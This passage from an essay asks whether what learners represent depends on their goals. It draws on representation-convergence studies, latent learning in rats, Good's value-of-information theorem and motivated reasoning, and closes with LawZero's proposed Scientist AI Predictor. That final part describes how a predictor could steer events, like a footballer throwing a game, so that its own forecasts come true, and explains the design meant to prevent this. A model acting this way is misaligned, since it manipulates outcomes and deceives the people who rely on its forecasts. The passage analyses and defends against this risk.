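They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but perhaps not on anything more global. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle wrote about relations between things.

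Koepke, Zverev and colleagues object in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that these neighbours aren't really local. The ten nearest of 1,024 captions are the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small, a model may pair two quite different things because nothing closer is available. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car.

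They therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when the number of neighbours, *k*, was always 1% of the collection. They concluded that pictures and words lead models to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models they tested, the newest no longer became more like vision models as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

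Koepke and colleagues also compared models that learned from the same kind of data, and the overlap between their neighbours stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. One pair was DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, and the vision half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. So changing the objective altered the neighbours much less than changing from pictures to words did.

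*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a more global kind of convergence. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and finds that these also become more alike in more capable models. It concludes that the models converge on a structure of relations, which is separate from whether their distances match.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. If two models have the same distances, they must also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbours and spanning trees. But two models can have all the same neighbours and still have different trees and distances. The 2024 hypothesis was about something close to a full match, but its evidence came from neighbours.

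They also found problems with the later studies. A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models, so agreement on trees is mostly agreement on nearest neighbours. The correction for chance matches can also create or remove a trend. In the LLaMA family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, but in the Pythia family it barely changed the correlation. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and processed the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

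Their objection to *Back into Plato's Cave* seems weaker. They point out that adding inputs at a fixed *k* makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the fall in overlap. But Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to make the test stricter, and the image and language models failed it.

The evidence therefore seems to support agreement on broad categories, but not close agreement between pictures and words. Whether the overall geometry converges is still open, and the answer can depend on small technical choices. In one model family, the correlation between model size and CKA with vision models at middle depth was 0.70 with Huh and colleagues' method of limiting extreme values, but −1.00 with plain normalisation. A researcher who hoped for either result could find a defensible procedure that produced it.

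### The same order, different distances

Shi and colleagues also worked out what two contrastive objectives would leave in a model's representations in an idealised case. Contrastive objectives reward a model for giving similar representations to inputs that belong together, such as two crops of one photograph, and different representations to other inputs.

Let *r* be how many times more often two inputs occur as a matching pair than they would by chance. A learner trained with the first objective, InfoNCE, ends up with a similarity between the two inputs that rises with the logarithm of *r*. A learner trained with the second, the spectral contrastive loss, ends up with a similarity proportional to *r* itself. Since the logarithm of a number always rises with the number, both learners rank all pairs of inputs in the same order. But if *D* is a squared distance in the first representation,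 the corresponding squared distance in the second is

2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)),

where *t* is a setting called the temperature. For *t* = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The second pair is still further apart, but by 37% instead of 100%.

In this case the objective has affected the representations, but it is hard to see the difference between them as a disagreement about the world. Both learners have learned the same facts about which inputs go together, and anyone who knew the formula could convert one representation into the other. The difference would matter to an engineer who used a fixed distance as the cut-off for "similar", but not to one who needed only the nearest match.

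Even in the idealised model, the learners needed about 17 billion examples before 94 of 96 pairs had the same order for all 28 distances among eight inputs. When Shi and colleagues trained ordinary image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs differed even in which inputs were neighbours. The best order-preserving conversion removed only 15% of the difference that remained after simple rescaling. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks contradicted several of their predictions. The theorem shows that two objectives can differ harmlessly, but this doesn't explain most of the difference between the trained networks.

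### Changing only the objective

It is hard to isolate the effect of the objective by comparing existing models, because they usually differ in other ways too. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) includes a better-controlled comparison of 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different visual task.

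A study of 162 vision models used 22,248 pictures of objects and broke each model's table of similarities between the pictures into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every picture a weight, so one might have high weights for animals and another for red things. The study then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recurrence. The highest score was 0.54.

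Among the 25 matched networks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes shared the most with other models, followed by those trained on three-dimensional and geometric tasks, and then those trained on two-dimensional tasks. Removing noise from pictures came last. After the researchers set aside two tasks that didn't fit any group, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in the networks' scores. All 25 scored below the whole collection's median of 0.22, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12.

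The ranking depends on which models were compared, because the score measures how much a network has in common with this particular collection. At least 64 of the 162 models learned to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so an object classifier will have more in common with them than a network that removes noise. Mahner and colleagues warn that their models are biased towards tasks that humans find useful.

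The comparisons showed no single factor, such as architecture, objective or training data, that explained the scores across the whole collection, but some of them were small. Among ten networks that learned without labels, contrastive objectives led to higher scores than other objectives. The estimated effect was large, but the sample was too small to establish it.

In *Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets* (2025), Laure Ciernik and colleagues found that the training objective affects whether two models that represent one kind of image similarly, such as photographs of animals, also represent another kind similarly, such as satellite images. Similarities between models trained on images alone, without labels or captions, carried over from one dataset to another better than similarities between image classifiers or between models trained on images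 with text. Labels and captions may therefore make models agree about the things people label and describe, without making them agree as consistently about other things.

*Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas, 2026) is weak evidence for the effect of objectives, although it appears to show that effect very plainly. The study used questionnaires about 757 preschool children and their teachers in Cyprus. A model trained to match teachers with children put the right child among its top ten candidates 56% of the time. When the researchers also trained it to predict the children's behaviour, the figure fell to 4%, and the children formed more distinct groups.

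But neither model could predict the children's scores on a standard measure of behavioural difficulties. R² was −0.045 for the first model and −0.009 for the second, so both did worse than guessing the average score for every child. Cao and colleagues also do not describe testing the matches on a separate set of children, so the first model may have memorised them. The teachers filled in the questionnaires about the children, so a model could have matched a teacher to a child by recognising how that teacher fills in forms. The study shows that the two training procedures produced different groupings, but not that either grouping captured something real about the children.

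### Differences that nobody chose

Two representations can differ even if their designers' interests didn't. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

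In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks soon reached accuracies above 97% and within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations still differed. The average similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, was about 0.86 at the two layers compared, and the networks gave different answers for about 3% of the digits. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference had not faded after 50,000 training steps.

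The networks were tiny, and Mutlu reports no comparison with pairs of networks that had the same training history but differed in some trivial way, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the order of training. The difference also seems to have had little effect on how useful the representations were. When he trained a new classifier on each network's representation, with 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

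Two models can make the same predictions but represent the data differently. Suppose a model calculates a mushroom's risk by multiplying a number for colour and a number for shape by separate weights and adding the results. Doubling the colour number and halving its weight leaves the risk the same but changes the distances between mushrooms in the representation. More data can't settle which version is right, because both fit equally well.

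Shi and colleagues trained simple networks to compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Without a penalty for large weights, each run kept traces of its random starting weights, so none of the 48 pairs of runs matched on neighbours or distances to within the researchers' tolerance, however much data they had. With the penalty, runs matched reliably from 4,096 examples onward. Random starting weights aren't an interest, but someone has to decide whether to add the penalty.

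### Factors that data cannot separate

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result in 2019, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They showed that a model cannot discover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, so that one number in its representation stands for size, another for colour, and so on, without further assumptions about the models or the data. Many researchers had hoped that models could do this.

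Suppose a mushroom's cap width *a* and stem height *b* are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling. Now define

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2.

Like *a* and *b*, *u* and *v* are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. One could call *u* "overall size" and *v* "top-heaviness". A learner that sees only photographs can't tell whether they were generated from *a* and *b* or from *u* and *v*, because both accounts give every photograph the same probability. *a* is also no simpler than *u*, because *a* can be defined as (*u* + *v*)/√2. Goodman's "green" and "grue" can likewise be defined in terms of each other.

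The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, not only the bell curves in the example. For any such factors, infinitely many alternative sets fit the data exactly as well, with every new factor mixing all the old ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which ones had separated the factors.

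Somebody has to supply an assumption, but it need not reflect what anyone wants. For example, the forager could photograph each mushroom twice, before and after its cap opens, while its stem stays the same height. A learner that assumes only one factor changed between the photographs has a reason to prefer *a* and *b*, because opening the cap changes only one of them but both *u* and *v*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) cites later theorems on which representations do converge, provided that training finds the best solution and the data-generating process is suitable. These theorems are consistent with Locatello's because they add the kind of assumption his result calls for.

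### Traces of next-word prediction

Most language models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and this leaves traces in their behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that such a model should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely.

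One can think of this as a prior outweighing the evidence. Suppose a model's decoding favours an unusual word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as likely in ordinary text. Under Bayes' rule, the common word is then 5 times as likely as the unusual one. Relying on the prior in this way would be sensible when reading a smudged letter, but a cipher of this kind has exactly one right answer. A learner that applied the cipher's rule correctly would be certain of that answer, so the prior would make no difference.

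In a follow-up from October 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, which was further trained to reason step by step. It did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. It also tended to reason at greater length on unlikely answers. These error rates are a poor guide to today's far more capable models. The length of a model's reasoning may be a better measure, because it could reveal a preference for likely text even in a model that gets every answer right.

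The model's preference for likely text doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's interests. Predicting text is an accuracy goal, and how likely a sentence is doesn't depend on which message a reader hopes for. The trouble is that the designers trained the model to predict what people tend to write, and the user asked a different question.

### A shared world or shared purposes

When different models' representations converge, the cause might be the world they all learn about, or it might be that people train them on similar data, with similar architectures, for similar purposes. Convergence would be a sign of neutrality only if the shared world caused it, since learners with the same interests could agree just because they share those interests.

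Simon and colleagues suggest that convergence may ultimately come from structure in the data. For example, many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistical patterns, and word frequencies follow much the same law in many languages. Mahner and colleagues offer evidence from macaques, which don't learn from captioned photographs on the internet. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions were better at predicting the activity of cells in the macaques' visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the architecture alone can't explain what the models share.

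But macaques are primates, with eyes and needs much like ours, and the pictures showed everyday objects that people have names for. Mahner and colleagues also found that, of nine models given extra training on human judgements of similarity, eight had come to share more with the rest of the collection. We would expect this result whether the common dimensions reflect human concerns or humans and models are both learning the structure of the same world.

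Language models are particularly doubtful evidence that learning can be free of interests, because they learn about the world mainly from what people thought worth writing down. Someone who captions a photograph "a death cap under an oak" has already decided that the mushroom matters more than the beetle beside it. A vision model trained on photographs that people chose to take is shaped by some of the same decisions. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that researchers' habits and a wish for human-like systems might be making models more alike.

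Agreement between models also does not show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that what the Platonic hypothesis counts as genuine representation may be a spurious correlation. If every photograph of a death cap had an oak in the background, two models could agree perfectly on a dimension that tracked oaks rather than the mushroom.

The best way to separate the explanations is to keep the world the same and vary the data and the purpose. Existing experiments of this kind suggest that a shared world isn't enough. Mahner and colleagues compared four models that differed only in their training images. The one trained on faces alone scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The networks trained to remove noise also had little in common with the rest, though all the training pictures came from the same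 world. However, these learners had narrow data or narrow tasks, so the experiments don't show what would happen to a learner with purposes that were broad but unlike ours. Researchers could test that by training a capable model on recordings that people had neither selected nor described, such as the echoes that reach a bat, and checking whether it sorts the contents of a wood as existing models do.

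## How a learner's own goals affect what it learns

Unlike a network trained to remove noise from pictures, whose task is imposed on it, a hungry rat has its own goals. In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that an animal learned only through rewards, which strengthened the link between a situation and whatever the animal had just done there. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. If they were right, an animal would learn only how to get what it wanted.

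### Rats that learned before there was food

Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with six T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day, another found none until day 7, and a third found none until day 3. Croake's (1973) review of such experiments, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, reports that the rats that had not yet found food entered as many dead ends on day 7 as on day 1. Once they had found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as the rats that had been fed from the start.

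Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a longer version in 1930, with 14 junctions, over 17 days. One group of rats always found food, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure, shows that the rats that never found food improved only a little. The rats first fed on day 11 did about the same for ten days, and then their average fell from roughly seven errors on day 11 to roughly three on day 12. Over the last few days, they seemed to make even fewer errors than the rats that were always fed.

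Tolman concluded that the rats had learned the layout of the maze before they had any use for it. Psychologists call this latent learning, which depends on distinguishing between acquiring knowledge and using it. A rat with no food to reach has little reason to avoid dead ends, so counting its errors underestimates what it knows.

Croake lists two failed attempts to repeat Blodgett's experiment and suggests they failed because the experimenters used dry food where Blodgett had used wet mash. But the behaviourist Clark Hull took the successful experiments seriously enough to add a separate term for incentive to his theory of learning.

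### Whether exploring is its own reward

Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and identified persistent errors, including the claims that these experiments proved reward unnecessary and that behaviourists had no explanation for the results.

Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale explained how a rat's errors could fall suddenly when food is introduced, even if the rat has no map of the maze. A rat dislikes being stuck in a dead end, so getting out is a small reward, and the rat forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct path than of entering the dead end. The prospect of food then raises the rat's drive, which multiplies the strength of both habits and widens the gap between them. For example, if the habits have strengths of 0.30 and 0.25, the correct path leads by 0.05 when the drive is 1 and by 0.20 when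 it is 4. In 1951 Meehl and MacCorquodale found that rats in a copy of Blodgett's maze learned to avoid dead ends without any food or water.

Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) tested whether the benefit rats get from exploring a maze depends on its dead ends. Rats that had explored a maze with dead ends later found food there more efficiently than rats new to the maze. Rats that had explored only the correct path, or a honeycomb of alleys without dead ends, had no detectable advantage. This suggests that the first group had learned to avoid dead ends and not much else. The groups were small, though, so Jensen could have missed a modest effect.

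An experiment from 1949 is harder to explain without something like a map. Tolman and Henry Gleitman let 25 rats find food equally often in two different boxes, one on each side of a T-shaped maze. They then took the boxes to another room, where they fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. When they put the boxes back, 22 of the 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box. If each rat had chosen at random, the probability that at least 22 would have turned away from that side is about 1 in 13,000. The rats must therefore have learned which box was on which side during the original training, when it made no difference to how often they found food.

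Even this doesn't show that animals learn without any interest, because exploring may itself be a reward. *Seeking motivation and reward* (2022) describes experiments in which rodents worked for the chance to explore a place with no conventional reward, and monkeys worked to see out of a closed chamber. But "curiosity" could become just another name for whatever makes an animal explore. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* notes that the link between curiosity and exploration is hard to test in other species, because researchers often treat exploration as a sign of curiosity.

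An interest in exploring may explain why a rat learned the maze, but it would not make the rat misjudge where the food was. An animal's present wants may still affect what it notices. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a maze with food at one end and water at the other. When the researchers later made them hungry or thirsty, the rats chose the right end more often than they would have by chance, but they failed to switch when the need changed the next day. In a similar experiment, Irving Maltzman put a companion rat beyond each end box, and the rats exploring the maze failed to learn where the food and water were. Croake thinks they may have been too interested in their companions to notice.

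### What models fail to learn in passing

Some AI systems are worse at latent learning than Tolman's rats. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 4,096 invented codes. Each code replaced 40 input symbols with other symbols. The training data contained a full definition of every code and many messages written in it, but for some codes the researchers kept certain symbols out of all the messages.

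The trained model could recite the definitions, including the entries that no message had used, and could apply those entries when it was shown the definition. But it almost always failed to encode a message with them from memory. Another model learned 20,000 facts of the form "dax are fiercer than fep", along with the reversed form ("fep are meeker than dax") of all but 200. It could reverse a fact it had just been shown, but it could not produce the 200 missing reversals.

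The closest parallel to the rats was an agent trained in simulated mazes, each containing 20 objects. During training, it had to find 15 of them. It passed the other five many times but never had to go to them in that maze. It was much worse at finding those five later, even when training had also required it to reconstruct everything it saw. So the agent had stored information about those objects, but in a form that suited the tasks it had practised.

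Lampinen and colleagues then gave the models a kind of episodic memory. Before each task, they supplied a relevant record from training, mixed with irrelevant ones in most experiments. This largely solved the codes and reversals and helped in the mazes, although the agent remained far better at finding objects it had practised finding. Irrelevant records alone did not help.

The models also needed practice in using what they retrieved. Without training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals only to about 12%. The researchers chose the relevant records themselves, so the experiments don't show that a model could find the right one among millions. Models sometimes succeed without retrieval if there are other clues. A model that has learned that eagles resemble other birds may guess that eagles have wings without having read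 it.

It is worth keeping the original records, as the forager did with her yields, because a model with access to its past episodes can work out things that its training task never required.

### How goals choose the data

A wild animal decides where to go, so its goals affect which data it receives, whereas a rat in an experiment goes where the experimenter puts it.

Suppose patch A always yields 5 baskets of mushrooms, and patch B yields 0 or 20 with equal chance. B yields twice as much on average, but the forager doesn't know this. She tries each patch once and from then on goes to whichever has the higher average so far. If B yields 0 on her first visit, she never returns to B and continues to rate it at 0, however long she forages. A neighbour who divides his visits evenly between the patches will come to rate B near 10.

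The forager calculates her average the same way for both patches, but her choice of patch determines which errors she can correct. If B yields 20 on her first visit, she overrates it, but she goes back, and her average drifts down towards 10. If she underrates B enough to stay away, she gets no new data to correct her estimate.

One can calculate how often this happens. Keep a running score of how far B is ahead of what A would have yielded over the same number of visits, in units of 5 baskets. A yield of 0 lowers the score by 1 and a yield of 20 raises it by 3. She leaves B when the score first falls below zero. Let *q* be the chance that the score ever falls one unit below where it is now. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 3 and then has to fall by one unit four times, so

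*q* = 1/2 + *q*⁴/2, which gives *q* ≈ 0.54.

About 54% of foragers who follow this rule will eventually abandon the better patch for good. An outsider who averaged the village's estimates of B would get a figure that was too low, even if every entry were true.

The rule is crude because it relies on a single visit to establish what a place always yields. Suppose the forager uses Bayes' rule and starts with even odds on two hypotheses: B is barren and always yields 0, or B yields 0 or 20 with equal chance. After one yield of 0, the probability that B is not barren falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3, and its expected yield is 10/3, or about 3.3 baskets. If she cares only about each day's dinner, she keeps going to A, and the probability stays at 1/3 because she gets no new data about B.

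Her belief is poorly informed, but her goal has not biased it. Anyone with the same prior and records would agree with her. She also can't expect to push her belief in a chosen direction by choosing which patch to visit. Another visit to B has a 1/6 chance of yielding 20, which would make her certain that the patch is good, and a 5/6 chance of yielding 0, which would lower the probability to 1/5. Her expected probability after the visit is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/3, the same as before the visit.

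She would gather better data if she planned further ahead. One more visit to B loses her an expected 5 − 10/3 = 5/3 baskets. If it reveals that B is good, she gains an average of 5 baskets on every later visit. With *N* visits left after this one, the expected gain is 5*N*/6, which exceeds the loss when *N* is more than 2. But planning ahead doesn't guarantee that she will learn the truth. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that even someone who experiments optimally, but values future rewards less than present ones, may settle permanently on the worse option.

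A learner that seeks knowledge for its own sake still has to choose what to find out. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares artificial agents that seek novelty, less uncertainty, or control over what happens next. In simple grid worlds, agents with different motives explored differently.

How a learner explores can also affect what it later finds easy to learn. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes experiments in which the design of the unrewarded phase significantly affected how well rats learned once there was food. It explains this with successor representations, a kind of map of how often each place tends to follow each other place, given how the learner usually moves. Two rats that walked the same maze in different ways would have different maps, even if neither was wrong about where the walls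 were.

### When information is free

The forager sometimes has a reason to avoid a patch, because visiting it costs her a meal. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that she has no such reason to refuse information that costs nothing. Let *a* be an act, *e* a possible piece of evidence and *u* her utility. Then

Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)].

The left side is what she can expect if she looks at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is what she can expect if she chooses now. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always look and then do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if some possible result would make a different act better.

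For example, suppose a mushroom has a 0.08 chance of being poisonous, and the forager again loses 9 from eating a poisonous one and 1 from throwing away a safe one. Eating it has an expected loss of 0.72 and throwing it away 0.92, so she would eat it. Now a neighbour offers her a free test that is right 90% of the time. If she throws the mushroom away after a positive result and eats it after a negative one, her expected loss is 0.92 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.164.

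This result holds whatever the learner wants, so learners with very different goals share a reason to seek evidence. It also means an ideal learner has no reason to deceive itself. A mushroom seller may want his customers to believe that red caps are safe, but if he eats them himself, he is better off knowing how likely they are to be safe.

But the theorem needs several assumptions. The learner must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has shown that someone who instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reasonably turn down free evidence. Gathering the evidence must not change the facts or how other people behave. If the seller's customers know that he has tested his stock, they may refuse to buy until he shows them the results. The learner must also care only about what happens, not about what it believes,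 which isn't true of someone who would rather not know whether they have an incurable disease.

Learning that is free of the learner's goals must also leave those goals unchanged. AI training may not meet this condition, because it can change a model's goals as well as its knowledge, and the model's existing goals can influence what changes.

### Wishful updating

People care about their beliefs for their own sake, so they may be tempted to distort them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence in "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990). In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while among men coffee drinking made no such difference.

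The women differed in this way only when the article described the danger as serious. Heavy coffee drinkers might have had better evidence, such as years of good health, but it is hard to see why their evidence would be better for serious diseases than for mild ones.

Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. They find one by searching their memories selectively, much as the forager chooses patches. People may also search for longer when they dislike an answer. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people used a paper strip to test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often.

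Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a more direct distortion in 2011. They asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them the average chance for people like them, and later asked them to estimate again. People moved further towards the average when it was lower than their first estimate than when it was higher. They seemed to update their estimates more in response to good news than to bad.

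Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the apparent bias was a statistical artefact. Such an artefact can arise, for example, when two people with different estimates of the average risk of a disease both learn that it is 20%. Each has good reason to put their own odds at half the average person's, perhaps because neither smokes.

| Average risk they had assumed | Own risk before | Own risk after | Change in percentage points |
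|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 11.1% | −13.9 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11.1% | +5.8 |

Under Sharot's method, the first case would count as good news, because 20% is below 25%, and the second as bad news, because 20% is above 5.3%. The first person's estimate moved more than twice as far, although it started much closer to 20%. Both people applied Bayes' rule perfectly, but the difference looks like optimism.

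People at higher risk than average can show the opposite pattern, so the overall effect depends on who takes part. Shah and colleagues found in simulations that unbiased agents could appear optimistic. In five experiments, they compared people's answers with what Bayes' rule required and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They also admitted that every available test had serious weaknesses. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the bias remained after several further checks.

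The evidence that wishes affect how people search for reasons therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they affect how people weigh a number they have just read. This matters for building a neutral learner, because a learner with an impartial updating rule can still search selectively.

### Preferences written as beliefs

The argument so far has assumed that a learner's beliefs and preferences are separate, as they are in Bayesian decision theory. Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, instead treats preferences as prior beliefs about what the learner will observe. On this account, a mammal expects its body to be at about 37°C, and it shivers or looks for shade to make the expectation come true.

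In a common version of the theory, an agent gives each plan a score:

score = expected information gain + E[ln *C*(*o*)].

Here *o* is what the agent will observe and *C*(*o*) is the probability its preferences assign to that observation. Suppose the forager's *C* is 0.9 for being fed and 0.1 for going hungry. The left path will feed her with probability 0.8, so the second term is 0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.54. The right path will feed her with probability 0.6, which gives −0.98. If neither path would teach her anything, she should go left. But if the right path would also answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers she thinks equally likely, its score rises by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to −0.29, and she should go right. The theory thus measures the value of information and the value of food in the same units.

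This version, however, still separates beliefs from preferences under other names. The forager predicts that she will be fed on the left path with probability 0.8, while her *C* gives being fed a probability of 0.9. Changing *C* leaves her predictions unchanged. We can write any utility *u* as such a prior by setting *C*(*o*) proportional to e^*u*(*o*), much as Richardson could write any cost as a belief. Calling *C* a belief therefore doesn't show that she expects to be fed because she wants to be.

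According to active inference, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of an arm that is already rising, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match. The brain must temporarily give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still. On this account, a preference displaces an accurate belief, and the false prediction causes the movement that makes it true. Designers of a disinterested AI predictor have to prevent this kind of self-fulfilling prediction. But a learner doesn't have to control its movements this way. An engineer can program a robot to store its arm's current position separately from the target position, so that changing the target doesn't alter the robot's estimate of where its arm is.

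## A predictor with no stake in outcomes

LawZero's planned system, the Scientist AI, is the most developed attempt to separate a learner's beliefs from anyone's wishes. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can question, rather than to a human scientist, because human scientists have politics and allegiances. Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, sends it questions and controls which answers are released.

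Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want the Predictor to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and no goals.

### From a market sign to a probability

Suppose the training text includes a sign from the mushroom seller's stall that reads "My red caps are safe". An ordinary language model would learn to predict such words, and so learn what sellers write. LawZero would first rewrite the text as a record of who claimed what, a step called contextualisation. The record would read "A sign on the seller's stall in October stated: 'My red caps are safe'", which is true even if the red caps are deadly.

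Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They use a different format, called factual syntax, for direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems, and the Predictor also uses it for hypotheses. As a hypothesis, "The seller's red caps are safe" is a latent variable, which is never observed directly and which the Predictor has to infer. A component called the Explainer suggests latent variables that might explain a record, such as whether the seller needs to clear old stock. When the record is a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true.

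Suppose the rest of the data give the seller's red caps a 0.32 chance of being safe. The seller would put up the sign with probability 0.95 if they were safe and 0.8 if they were poisonous, because he wants to sell them either way. Then

P(sign) = 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.85,

P(safe | sign) = (0.32 × 0.95) / 0.848 ≈ 0.36.

The Predictor should answer 0.85 when asked how likely the seller is to put up such a sign, and 0.36 when someone who has seen the sign asks whether the red caps are safe. If the same claim came from a laboratory that is right 90% of the time, the second answer would be 0.81. A hundred copies of the seller's sign would add almost no evidence, because his decision to print them explains them all. The Predictor treats the seller's interest, which shaped the text, as another fact about the world.

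Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and somebody has to decide which records to put in factual syntax. By their definition, only measurements, computations and proofs qualify. But they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions people drew from measurements. Few would dispute either, but a loose standard would let whoever applies it record contested conclusions as observations.

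Yoshua Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the verified facts are mainly there to teach the Predictor the syntax. People could then use that syntax to ask about psychology or politics, where nearly all the data are communication acts. Bengio and colleagues assume that the syntax will keep its meaning in these subjects. They argue that a single fact, such as the presence of a poison, can explain a laboratory report, an illness and a neighbour's warning, whereas a theory that refers only to what people said would need a separate explanation for each.

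This is plausible, but the meaning of a latent variable could still drift, for example from "safe" to "what sellers call safe". Bengio (2025) named this kind of drift in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* when an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He thought it unlikely but could not rule it out.

The Predictor is a network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which nobody can compute exactly. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions, and the contextualised records update it. For a harder question, the system can sample several sets of explanatory statements from the Explainer, use the Predictor to evaluate each set, and average the results. For example, a sketch of a proof might justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate estimate.

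### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of its deployed predictions never influence which version of the Predictor is selected. Bengio and colleagues prohibit the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing among saved versions from favouring a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its answers.

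If LawZero released two versions for a month and kept the one with the more accurate record, it would break the rule, because a version can improve its record by making events easier to predict. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup footballer who predicts that his own team, Brazil, will lose, and then throws the game.

The Predictor can still learn about consequences. It may be trained to predict what would happen if a newspaper printed a certain forecast. Training penalizes it when its answer differs from the posterior, but never because the forecast had bad effects. Engineers may later add records of those effects to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it. In practice, this retraining could let consequences shape the Predictor. A company that keeps retraining its predictors and drops the designs its customers dislike is selecting by consequences, even if each training run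 follows the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the condition. If the prior treats two futures as interchangeable, training should treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, the actual probability equals the announced one. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering the marker.

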